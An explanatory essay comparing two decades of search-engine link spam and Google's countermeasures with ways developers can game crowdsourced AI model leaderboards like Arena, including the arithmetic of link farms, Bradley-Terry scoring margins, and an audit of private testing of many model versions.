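# What two decades of search engine spam suggest about gaming crowdsourced model leaderboards

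## How do search engines and model leaderboards turn public behaviour into a ranking?

A search engine answers a query with a list of web pages, best first. A crowdsourced model leaderboard is a similar list of AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In both, a formula works out the order from people's links to a page, clicks on a result, or votes for one of two answers, rather than from the judgment of company staff or a panel of experts. So anyone who can manufacture the links, clicks or votes can change the ranking.

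People have manipulated search engines since the late 1990s through search spam, which means creating pages, links or clicks to raise a search ranking rather than to serve readers. Crowdsourced leaderboards are much younger (the largest opened in 2023), and the companies on them now have strong reasons to want a higher place. The history of search is therefore an obvious guide to what might happen to leaderboards and which defences might help. How good a guide it is depends on how the two kinds of ranking work.

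### Links as votes

The web search engines of the mid-1990s relied mostly on the words on a page. A page that used the words of the query often, and in prominent places, ranked near the top. This was a weakness because the owner of a page controls every word on it. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described a search engine called Google that also used the links on other people's pages, which the owner mostly did not control. They called their link-based score PageRank.

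PageRank treats a link as a vote for the page it points to. The votes are unequal. A link from a page that itself ranks high is worth more than a link from an obscure one, and a page splits its vote evenly among all the pages it links to. In the form most textbooks use, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to p, and L(q) is the number of outgoing links on page q. The damping factor c is usually 0.85.

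Each score depends on other scores, so a computer starts by giving every page the same score, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats until the scores stop changing. A page's PageRank is also the share of time that a person clicking at random forever would spend on it. At each step, this surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web.

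In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. The scores settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as high because C's whole vote goes to A, while A's vote is split between B and C.

Every page gets the first term of the formula, (1 − c)/N, even a page that nobody links to or reads. The amount is tiny, but someone who makes a great many pages can collect it on each one and pass it to a single target page through links, which is the idea behind a link farm.

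From the start, Google ranked results by combining PageRank with a measure of how well a page's text matched the query, and it counted the wording of incoming links as part of that text. Search engines later added many other signals, including records of which results people click. Google has never published its full ranking formula.

### Where Arena came from

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that matters most here, began as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a research collective called LMSYS. The launch post of 3 May 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported 4,700 votes after about a week. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and people began to call it LMArena after the new address. Two Berkeley postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and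 the professor Ion Stoica turned it into a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

Since then "Arena" with a capital letter has meant this company, while an arena is any platform where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The French government runs one called Compar:IA, mainly for conversations in French. Design Arena covers websites, images and other visual work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has arenas for generated images, video and speech. A commercial rival called Yupp closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Arena is by far the largest and best documented, so most research on gaming these rankings uses it.

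### One battle, step by step

A single comparison on Arena is called a battle. It starts when a user types a prompt, which is a question or instruction for the models. Arena sets no questions of its own. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their method, gives two reasons for this: people have more reason to use the site if they can ask what they like for free, and their prompts resemble real use.

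The software then draws two models, and new or leading models may come up more often than the rest. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least one publicly available model in every battle, and two in at least a fifth of battles. The other battles can include one unreleased model, which developers can test under a code name.

The user sees both answers without the models' names and votes for the better one. In the version Chiang and colleagues described, an undecided user could keep chatting with both models or choose "tie" or "both are bad".

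The site reveals which model wrote which answer only after the vote. A voter who knew the names beforehand could back a favourite. Arena's *FAQ* says that a vote cast after the reveal does not count towards the ranking. Votes from the separate mode in which users pick the two models themselves do not count either. If the user enters another prompt after voting, the software draws a new pair of models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

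Arena now shows battles to some users who did not ask for one. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and since 12 May 2026 it has counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model so that the biases would not affect the scores.

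Arena excludes some votes before it calculates the ranking. Some users ask the models who made them, which defeats the anonymity, and in July 2025 Arena tightened the filter that removes these conversations, which carried under 4% of votes. A second filter removes some of the duplicates when many people submit the same prompt, which excludes about 10% of votes.

### From votes to scores

What remains is a long record of who beat whom. To turn it into one number per model, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It assumes that each competitor has a fixed strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

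P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Research papers usually write the same formula with e instead of 10 and without the 400. Multiplying their coefficients by about 174 and adding any constant converts them to leaderboard points. The constant can be anything because only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1500 means nothing on its own.

The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated model should win about 64 battles in 100, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64.

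The leaderboard estimates the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beat B in 64 battles out of 100, B beat C in 64 out of 100, and A never met C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time. This is how a leaderboard can rank hundreds of models when many pairs have rarely met. It also means that a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, much as a link from a high-ranking page counts for more under PageRank. Arena gives all voters the same weight, however.

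Arena also gives less weight to battles between frequently matched pairs, because some models appear in far more battles than others. It lists a model only once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

Newspapers, and sometimes Chatbot Arena's own users, still call the result an Elo score. Elo is the chess rating system, which updates two players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Chatbot Arena originally used Elo, but LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to Bradley-Terry scores that December, keeping the Elo scale. Chiang and colleagues later justified the switch on the ground that Bradley-Terry scores are better statistical estimates.

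### How small the gaps are

The scores at the top of the leaderboard are very close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Arena's first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, so users would prefer the lower-ranked model about two times in five. Under the rating formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of only about 56 points.

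Scores in later tables are even closer together. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints Arena's overall table every week. Its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for early September 2026 listed the first model at 1507 and the twentieth at 1482. By the formula, that 25-point gap gives the first model a 53.6% win rate against the twentieth. In the site's table for 9 to 15 November, the gap was 39 points, from 1526 to 1487, which gives a win rate of 55.6%.

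The top of the board a week later, 16 to 22 November 2026, shows what this does to individual places. These are some of the rows as IT之家 printed them:

| Place | Model | Score and margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 |
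| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 |

Three models have the same printed score, but each has a different rank. The top ten span 26 points, which corresponds to a 53.7% win rate for the first model over the tenth.

The margins come from chance, and they shrink as votes accumulate. If a model would win exactly half its battles in the long run, luck alone will typically put its recorded win rate off by about 5 percentage points after 100 votes, which is worth about 35 points of score near the middle of the scale. After 10,000 votes, the typical error is half a percentage point, or 3.5 points of score. A margin that should hold 95 times in 100 is about double the typical error. For 4,262 votes, that gives ±10, the figure in the first row.

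Hays and colleagues estimate that each model receives thousands to tens of thousands of votes, but that any one pair of models typically receives only tens to hundreds. With so few votes and such narrow leads, they argue, small amounts of noise can substantially change the order. Deliberate changes can have the same effect. The two points between seventh and tenth place correspond to about 0.3 of a percentage point in win rate. For Claude Fable 5.2, with 5,216 votes, that is roughly fifteen votes going the other way. The same fifteen votes would make almost no difference to a gap of 100 points. Scores farther down the table are just as close together. The following week, according to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) rose from 29th to 27th while its score went up by one point, from 1482 to 1483.

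Ranks also move when nobody's votes change. Claude Opus 4.6 slipped from sixth to eighth that week as two new entries landed above it.

One remedy is to give models the same rank when they are too close to separate. Chiang and colleagues originally proposed ranking each model at one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margins of error. Hays and colleagues noted that Arena had stopped giving tied ranks by March 2026. IT之家 tells its readers to treat differences within the margin as ties. But in its headline for the last week of November, it said a new Gemini model had taken third place, even though its report gave the third and fourth models the same score of 1512.

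### How many votes there are

Published totals of Arena's votes are hard to compare because they count different things. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. Slides for the same paper at a machine learning conference that July (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*) gave a total of over 1.5 million. Fifteen months later, on 16 October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* leaderboard page showed only 1,324,542, probably because it counted a single category of prompts.

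Arena has also changed which votes it counts. On 5 August 2025 it began to include battles against models it no longer lists, which raised the displayed counts without changing how it computed the scores. In May 2026 it added the votes from converted chats. The Next Web reported that users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, a figure that seems to cover every type of content Arena ranks. How easily someone could disturb a ranking depends much less on these totals than on the number of votes for one model on one board, which can be a few thousand for a new model.

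### What a high place is worth

Most people who search click on one of the first few results, and few look at the second page. A high ranking therefore brings a website visitors it would otherwise have to pay to attract through advertising, and those visitors bring in sales or advertising income. A shop or publisher that depends on search traffic can lose substantial income if it falls several places.

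A model developer benefits less directly from a high rank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all routinely cite Arena ranks when they launch a model, according to The Next Web. Hays and colleagues write that the people who may act on these ranks include users choosing a model, organisations buying one, investors deciding which laboratory to fund, and researchers looking for methods worth copying. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on the basis of these scores. A developer may also want to rank first within a smaller group, such as models with freely downloadable weights or cheap models, and Hays and colleagues build their analysis around these smaller contests.

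Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before search engines counted links, a link was decent evidence that somebody had found a page useful, partly because the person making the link gained nothing by it. Once links brought rank, and rank brought money, people had a reason to link to pages whether or not they found them useful, and votes on an arena are open to the same pressure.

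Goodhart's law does not require fraud. When publishers write whatever seems to rank well in search, and developers train models to give the kind of answer voters like, the rankings drift away from what they were supposed to measure, even if every click and vote is sincere.

Other methods do involve faking, and many of these are forms of the Sybil attack, in which one participant gains influence by operating many identities that a system treats as independent. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the attack in 2002 and argued that a system with no trusted authority to vouch for identities can almost never rule it out, because one well-equipped participant can pose as many. On the web, the false identities are pages or whole sites, which cost very little to create. On an arena, they can be voters, or models if a developer enters one model several times under different names. The PageRank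 formula has no term for who owns a page, and the Bradley-Terry formula has none for who cast a vote or whether two entries are the same model.

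## How did link farms raise a page's rank, and what reduced their effect?

A link farm gathers the small score that PageRank gives every page and passes it to one target page. This is worth doing only because pages are so cheap. According to Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an additional page on a web server costs almost nothing. The main expenses are a domain name and an internet address for the server, which a spammer can spread over many pages or avoid by using a free blog host.

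Link farms were common by the mid-2000s. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out which link structures raise a page's rank most and notes that spammers already used all of them widely. A search marketer writing about the paper for Search Engine Roundtable stopped reading after the introduction because the methods were so familiar (*Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, 2005). *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* (Du, Shi and Zhao, 2007) cites estimates that spam of all kinds made up 6 to 8% of the pages in a search engine's index in 2002 and 15 to 18% in 2003 and 2004.

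### The arithmetic of a farm

Take a farm with one target page and k boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to the farm. Write t for the target's PageRank and b for the PageRank of each boosting page. As before, c is the damping factor and N is the number of pages on the web. The target splits its vote k ways, and each boosting page gives its whole vote to the target, so

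b = (1 − c)/N + c × t/k

t = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b

Putting the first equation into the second gives

t = (1 − c)/N + ck(1 − c)/N + c²t

Moving c²t to the left and dividing both sides by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves

t = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target's score is 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. The average page scores 1/N, so the target scores about 460 times the average with no links from anyone else's pages. Each additional boosting page adds about 0.46 of an average page's score.

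The farm's 1,001 pages have a combined score of exactly 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, so the farm as a whole gains nothing. The boosting pages have about 541/N of this and the target has the other 460/N. A farm concentrates the score that the formula gives to every page, and making more pages is the only way to increase the total without outside links.

The links back to the boosting pages greatly increase the target's score. If the target linked instead to outside pages that never led back, its score would be about 128 times the average. With these links, a random surfer who reaches the target goes to a boosting page and straight back, repeatedly, until a random jump takes them elsewhere. With c = 0.85, each arrival produces an average of 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6, visits to the target.

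An ordinary site owner could multiply the PageRank of a page that already had some incoming links by adding one false page, without building a link farm. The owner replaced all the original page's outgoing links with a single link to the new page, which linked straight back. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman analysed this trick in *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006), treating the extra pages as a Sybil attack. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, put the gain at a factor of 3 to 4 for typical damping factors.

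Farm owners could raise their target pages' scores further by cooperating. If two farms of 1,000 boosting pages each link their targets to each other, and both targets stop linking back to their boosting pages, each target's score rises from about 460 to about 851 times the average by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula. The targets now pass score back and forth, and each boosting page keeps only the minimum, 0.15 of an average page's score.

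Larger alliances can cause conflicts of interest. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages. If every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest farm gained most. If the targets formed a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm did worse than it would have done alone, so its owner would have had reason to leave or to charge the others for staying.

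Links from real pages raise a target page's score far more than links from fake ones. A link from a page with 100 times the average score and ten outgoing links raises it about as much as 67 boosting pages do. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that the score coming in from outside was fixed. Du and colleagues showed that this was a mistake, because a spammer who can put one link on a blog can usually put several there. In a web of six pages, they raised a target's score from 0.4223 to 0.4245 by adding a link from an outside page to one of the boosting pages. The best farm still has much the same structure, except that outside links point to the boosting pages as well as the target.

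### Why a better formula was not enough

Some of a link farm's gain comes from details of PageRank that a search engine could change. Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed scoring a page by the probability that a surfer starting from a random page reaches it before the next random jump. Later visits do not count, so a page cannot raise its own score by sending the surfer in a loop. But a spammer can still raise a page's score by creating a thousand false pages that link to it, because the surfer may start on any of them.

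No formula that uses only links can remove that advantage, as Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) prove in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*. If a spammer builds a complete copy of the web, with the same pattern of links, the formula cannot distinguish the copy from the original. At least one of the two must receive half or more of the total score, and if it is the copy, the spammer has captured that share without acquiring any existing page. Nobody would copy the whole web, but the argument rules out any general guarantee of spam resistance.

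Link farms have less effect when the ranking formula uses information that a spammer cannot manufacture, such as a list of pages known to be legitimate. If the surfer's random jumps lead only to those pages, new pages start with no rank, and a spammer needs links that lead from the trusted pages to the farm. Farach-Colton and colleagues describe this as making the spammer spend money or effort to acquire pages that already have some rank.

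### TrustRank

Researchers at Stanford and Yahoo had already tested this idea on a large part of the web in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004). Their method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small number of sites by hand, and the good ones become seeds. The program then runs PageRank with random jumps that go only to the seeds. Trust passes along links, shrinking at each step and dividing among all the links on a page, so a site many links away from any seed receives little.

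The test used the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index, in which several billion pages were grouped into 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach many others. Spam was common near the top of this list, partly because spammers had copied an entire public web directory. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, the researchers checked 1,250 by hand and kept only 178. Each seed had to be run by an identifiable organisation, such as a government agency, university or company, to make it less likely to turn into spam later.

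They then sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had only 86 sites and the second 665. They also sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, and judged a sample of sites by hand. Almost 20% of the usable sample in the second PageRank group was spam, but the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

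The 20% figure is striking because the second group was hard to reach. Its 665 sites had, on average, about 2,300 times the score of an average site. By the formula above, an isolated farm would need roughly 5,000 boosting sites to match that, which suggests that many of the spammers in this group had large farms, alliances, links from real sites or some combination.

TrustRank was much less effective further down the ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the accepted sample would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and it would have missed 45% of the good sites. TrustRank also could not distinguish good from bad among the more than 13 million sites with no incoming links. One of the researchers did all the judging, after watching search company experts at work, so the figures also depend on one person's idea of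 spam. The results support using trusted seeds to remove spam from the top of a ranking, which is the part people see, but not to sort the rest.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later adapted the method to detect farms. They compared each site's ordinary PageRank with the score it received when random jumps went only to known good sites. A large difference meant the site's score came mostly from pages with no connection to the trusted part of the web. The method flagged 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them were targets of very large farms.

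Both methods fail when a trusted site links to a spam page. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012) describes later work by Chen and colleagues, who found many spam pages with links from good ones. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour consider such links harder to defend against than link farms, although they think farms may harm search engines more.

### Links from real pages

The easiest way for spammers to get a link from a real site was to post it themselves. Blogs, wikis and message boards let anyone post, and spammers used scripts to leave comments with links to their pages. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed to support a tag called nofollow. A blog could add it to every link in its comments, and search engines would then ignore those links when ranking the linked pages. The major blogging programs soon added the tag automatically.

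Matt Mullenweg, a founder of the blogging program WordPress, wrote in January 2007 that comment spam was a hundred times worse than two years earlier and that nofollow, which in theory removed the reason for it, had probably had little effect. This was one developer's estimate, but he also ran a comment-filtering service and was well placed to see the trend. A script can post to a million blogs for almost nothing, so spammers had little reason to find out which ones used the tag, and readers could still click on the links. The tag may have protected rankings without reducing the number of comments people had to delete.

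Nofollow also kept honest links from counting toward a page's rank. In 2007 Wikipedia applied it to all outside links on its English edition, so sources chosen by careful editors got no more credit than advertisements. In 2019 Google began treating the tag as a hint it could ignore, and added separate tags for paid links and for links posted by users.

Spammers could also buy links. By 2007, as Du and colleagues noted, owners of high-ranking pages were selling links at auction. The sellers advertised their pages' PageRank, which Google's browser toolbar then displayed on a scale from 0 to 10. A seller could easily fake this number by redirecting a page to google.com for a while, which made the toolbar show Google's score for the seller's page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) describes a forum discussion in which people noticed that the PageRank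 of sites selling links on eBay had dropped. Google had already acted against a link seller in 2002, when it cut the score of Search King, an Oklahoma company that brokered links. A federal court dismissed the company's lawsuit the next year on the ground that PageRank was an opinion, protected as free speech.

Spammers also buy expired domain names and fill them with spam, as *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes. Pages that linked to the old site often still do, which gives the new one incoming links. A private blog network is a collection of these sites made to look like unrelated blogs, whose owner uses them to link to a target or rents out the links. It is still a link farm, but its boosting pages have real incoming links and the target usually does not link back, so it lacks the dense, regular pattern that exposes a simple farm. Different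 names, histories and hosts can also make the sites look unrelated. One such network, Build My Rank, closed in March 2012 after Google removed most of its sites from the index.

### J.C. Penney

The best-known case of bought links involved J.C. Penney, one of the largest department store chains in the United States. In the months around Christmas 2010, it ranked at or near the top of Google's results for an improbably wide range of searches, including "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It even ranked above Samsonite for "samsonite carry on luggage". The New York Times asked a search specialist, Doug Pierce, to find out why, and David Segal reported the findings in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (February 2011).

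Pierce found 2,015 pages with phrases such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress" that linked directly to Penney's page for dresses. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes, including sites about casinos, cars and nuclear engineering. Someone had evidently paid for the links. Google considers the wording of links as well as their number, so both helped raise the page's rank. Penney denied knowing about the links and dismissed its search consultants.

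After Segal presented the evidence, Google confirmed that the links broke its rules and demoted the site by hand. Across the 59 searches Segal tracked, Penney's average position fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 by 10 February. For the Samsonite search, the store dropped from first to 71st within about two hours. The demotion lasted around 90 days.

Google could remove the benefit of bought links within hours once it knew about them, but finding them was harder. It had caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010, and had not gone back to check. The links then raised Penney's rankings through the busiest shopping season of the year. Penney said that only 7% of its website's visitors came from unpaid search results, so the penalty hurt it less than its fall in the rankings might suggest. Ninety days in 52nd place could have ruined a small shop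 that relied on search.

### From punishing sites to ignoring links

On 24 April 2012 Google released an update called Penguin, which automatically looked for unnatural links and demoted the sites that benefited. Google estimated that it noticeably affected 3.1% of searches in English. An affected site could recover only after its owner removed the bad links and Google ran Penguin again. The last gap between runs was almost two years, from October 2014 to September 2016.

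Penguin gave businesses a reason to fear links made by others. Site owners mostly cannot control who links to them, so if bad links could lower a site's rank, anyone could buy some and point them at a competitor. Search marketers call this tactic negative SEO (search engine optimisation). Google had once told site owners on its help pages that there was almost nothing a competitor could do to harm their ranking. In 2012 it changed this to say that it worked hard to prevent such harm. That October it released a disavow tool, which let owners list links for Google to ignore.

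It is unclear how often these attacks succeeded. Many site owners blamed rivals when their rankings fell, but outsiders could not see why Google had demoted a site, and owners who had bought bad links themselves had reason to blame someone else.

On 23 September 2016, Google announced that Penguin would run continuously and ignore spam links instead of demoting the whole site. A site now lost only the benefit those links had given it. This removed most of the reason to point spam links at a rival, at least through Penguin, and owners no longer had to wait years for Penguin to reassess their sites.

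Ignoring bought links instead of demoting the sites that benefit from them also made cheating less risky. Suppose a shop can buy links for $1,000 that will bring in $5,000 if Google misses them, and there is a 70% chance that Google will catch them. If Google only ignores the links it catches, the shop makes an average of $500. If Google also demotes the shop, costing it $10,000 in sales, the shop loses an average of $6,500. But demotion would also let a competitor spend $1,000 on bad links to the shop and have a 70% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. Demotion is a better deterrent only when the search engine knows who made the links. Google kept it for cases that its staff review by hand, as they had with Penney.

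Devaluing links also helps a search engine by giving spammers less information than a demotion would. A site's owner can notice a demotion, but when Google silently ignores a link, the buyer has no easy way to tell which links still count and may keep paying for it.

### SpamBrain and the declining value of links

Google now relies heavily on SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that it introduced in 2018 and first described publicly in 2022. In December 2022 Google began using it to neutralise links, by detecting both the sites that buy them and the sites that exist to pass them on. Google reported that SpamBrain found 50 times as many link spam sites in this update as were found in the previous link spam update, in July 2021. The increase suggests much better detection, or at least much wider use of it, but outsiders cannot tell how many sites SpamBrain missed because they do not know how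 many there were.

Google's policies in 2025 still prohibited buying or selling links for ranking, excessive link exchanges, and automated programs that create links. Paid links were acceptable if the seller tagged them so that they passed no ranking credit. A separate rule, added in March 2024, prohibited buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation. In its guidance on spam updates, Google also warned site owners that cleaning up after a link spam update might not restore their rankings, because the benefit from spam links is permanently lost once its systems remove their effect.

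Links have also become less important to ranking. Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, told a conference in April 2024 that the company needed very few links to rank pages and had made them less important over the years. Link farms may therefore have lost some of their effect for reasons that have little to do with catching spammers. Google could rely more on other signals, such as page text and clicks, though spammers had long since started trying to manipulate those too.

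## Can a developer climb a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model?

A developer that enters ten versions of a model on Arena gets ten scores, much as a spammer who makes ten pages gets ten small shares of PageRank. The developer can exploit this in three ways. It can test the versions privately and publish only the one that does best. It can put clones on the public leaderboard, where people will notice whichever ranks highest. Or it can enter different models that tend to lose to its main model but beat that model's rivals, a tactic that researchers who study voting systems call strategic nomination.

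Arena's rules allow private testing, and it is the only one of these practices that outsiders have documented on a large scale.

### The audit of private testing

Most of the public evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025). Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. In 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. That November they asked Arena's organisers about this and learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

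The researchers then assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private models from the data it publishes, so they used a script to look for those models on the site. The script collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It asked the anonymous models which models they were and who had trained them, then voted for a tie. Arena filters out such conversations, so this should not have affected the ranking.

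"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten private models and Amazon seven. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because models are sometimes wrong about who made them, and 14 private models gave no usable answer. The three months studied included Meta's preparations for a major release, so the counts may exaggerate how much more it tested than its rivals over a whole year.

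Singh and colleagues described this as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear. Some small laboratories may therefore not have known to ask.

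### How much luck adds to the best score

Chance makes some scores too high and others too low, so a developer that publishes the highest of several scores will tend to publish one that is too high.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and its true value. For a model with evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues put it at about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If a developer tests ten identical versions with 3,000 votes each, and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 10 points, too high.

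The same calculation gives these average excesses, in points, for other numbers of identical versions:

| Identical versions | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 30,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 5 |

Ten points is a small difference in quality, equivalent to a win rate of 51.4%. But on the crowded leaderboard of 16 to 22 November 2026, it would have moved the tenth model to seventh place or higher.

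Fresh votes reduce the excess, because the luck that made one version look best does not carry over to new voters. If Arena adds 3,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000, the average excess falls from 10 points to 5. After 27,000 fresh votes, it is 1 point. If Arena uses only the fresh votes, the score is as likely to be too low as too high.

The two sides initially disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues first published a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the width they had chosen for it. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

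In a revision of their paper, Singh and colleagues simulated individual battles and calculated Bradley-Terry scores from them. Testing 20 versions of differing quality raised the best score by about 50 points, although one summary in the paper still gives the old figure of 100 points for ten versions. For 50 identical versions, they calculated a gain of only 17.7 points, but their approximation runs somewhat high for numbers this small. The more exact figure is the 14 points in the table, which is close to Arena's 11. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much luck alone raises the best score, and most of the remaining gap between their figures comes from real differences between versions.

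### A lucky score or a better model?

Developers rarely have a reason to test 50 identical models. Near the end of training they usually have several candidates, made with different data or settings, and some are better than others. Singh and colleagues considered a case in which the candidates' true scores typically differ from their average by 20 points. In a more exact version of their calculation, with 50 candidates and 3,000 votes each, the best score is about 47 points above the average candidate's true score. Only about 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 would remain after fresh votes because voters do prefer the chosen version.

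Arena does not consider the real part of the gain a problem. It wrote in *Feedback on Figure 7* that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a good answer to the charge that the published score is false, because if fresh votes confirm the score, it correctly describes how often the released model wins.

It answers the charge of unfairness less well. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with slightly weaker models overtook a rival with stronger ones because it could choose among many versions, while the rival entered only one. The leaderboard would then rank the two released models correctly but give a misleading idea of which developer builds better models. Private testing also selects for whatever Arena's voters like, which may include an answer's length or tone as well as its usefulness.

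Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap was ordinary chance, as Arena argued, but it shows how chance can give a developer a choice between two places on the leaderboard for the same model.

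The other test used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had looked about equally good in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so Arena's voters probably preferred one of them, which Cohere could not have learned from its own tests.

### Unequal numbers of battles

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. For each developer, they calculated the largest share of a single day's battles that included any one of its models. This share was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. OpenAI's figure came from 34 of 100 battles on the day after it released GPT-4.5. Because each figure is the highest of several small daily samples, luck inflates it, much as it inflates the best of ten scores,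 especially for developers with many models. But luck is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between Reka and Google or OpenAI.

Arena did not deny the difference, and said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Appearing more often does not in itself raise a model's expected score, which depends on how often it wins and against whom. More appearances also make the score less subject to luck. The main advantage is that the developer receives more of the public's prompts, which it can use in training.

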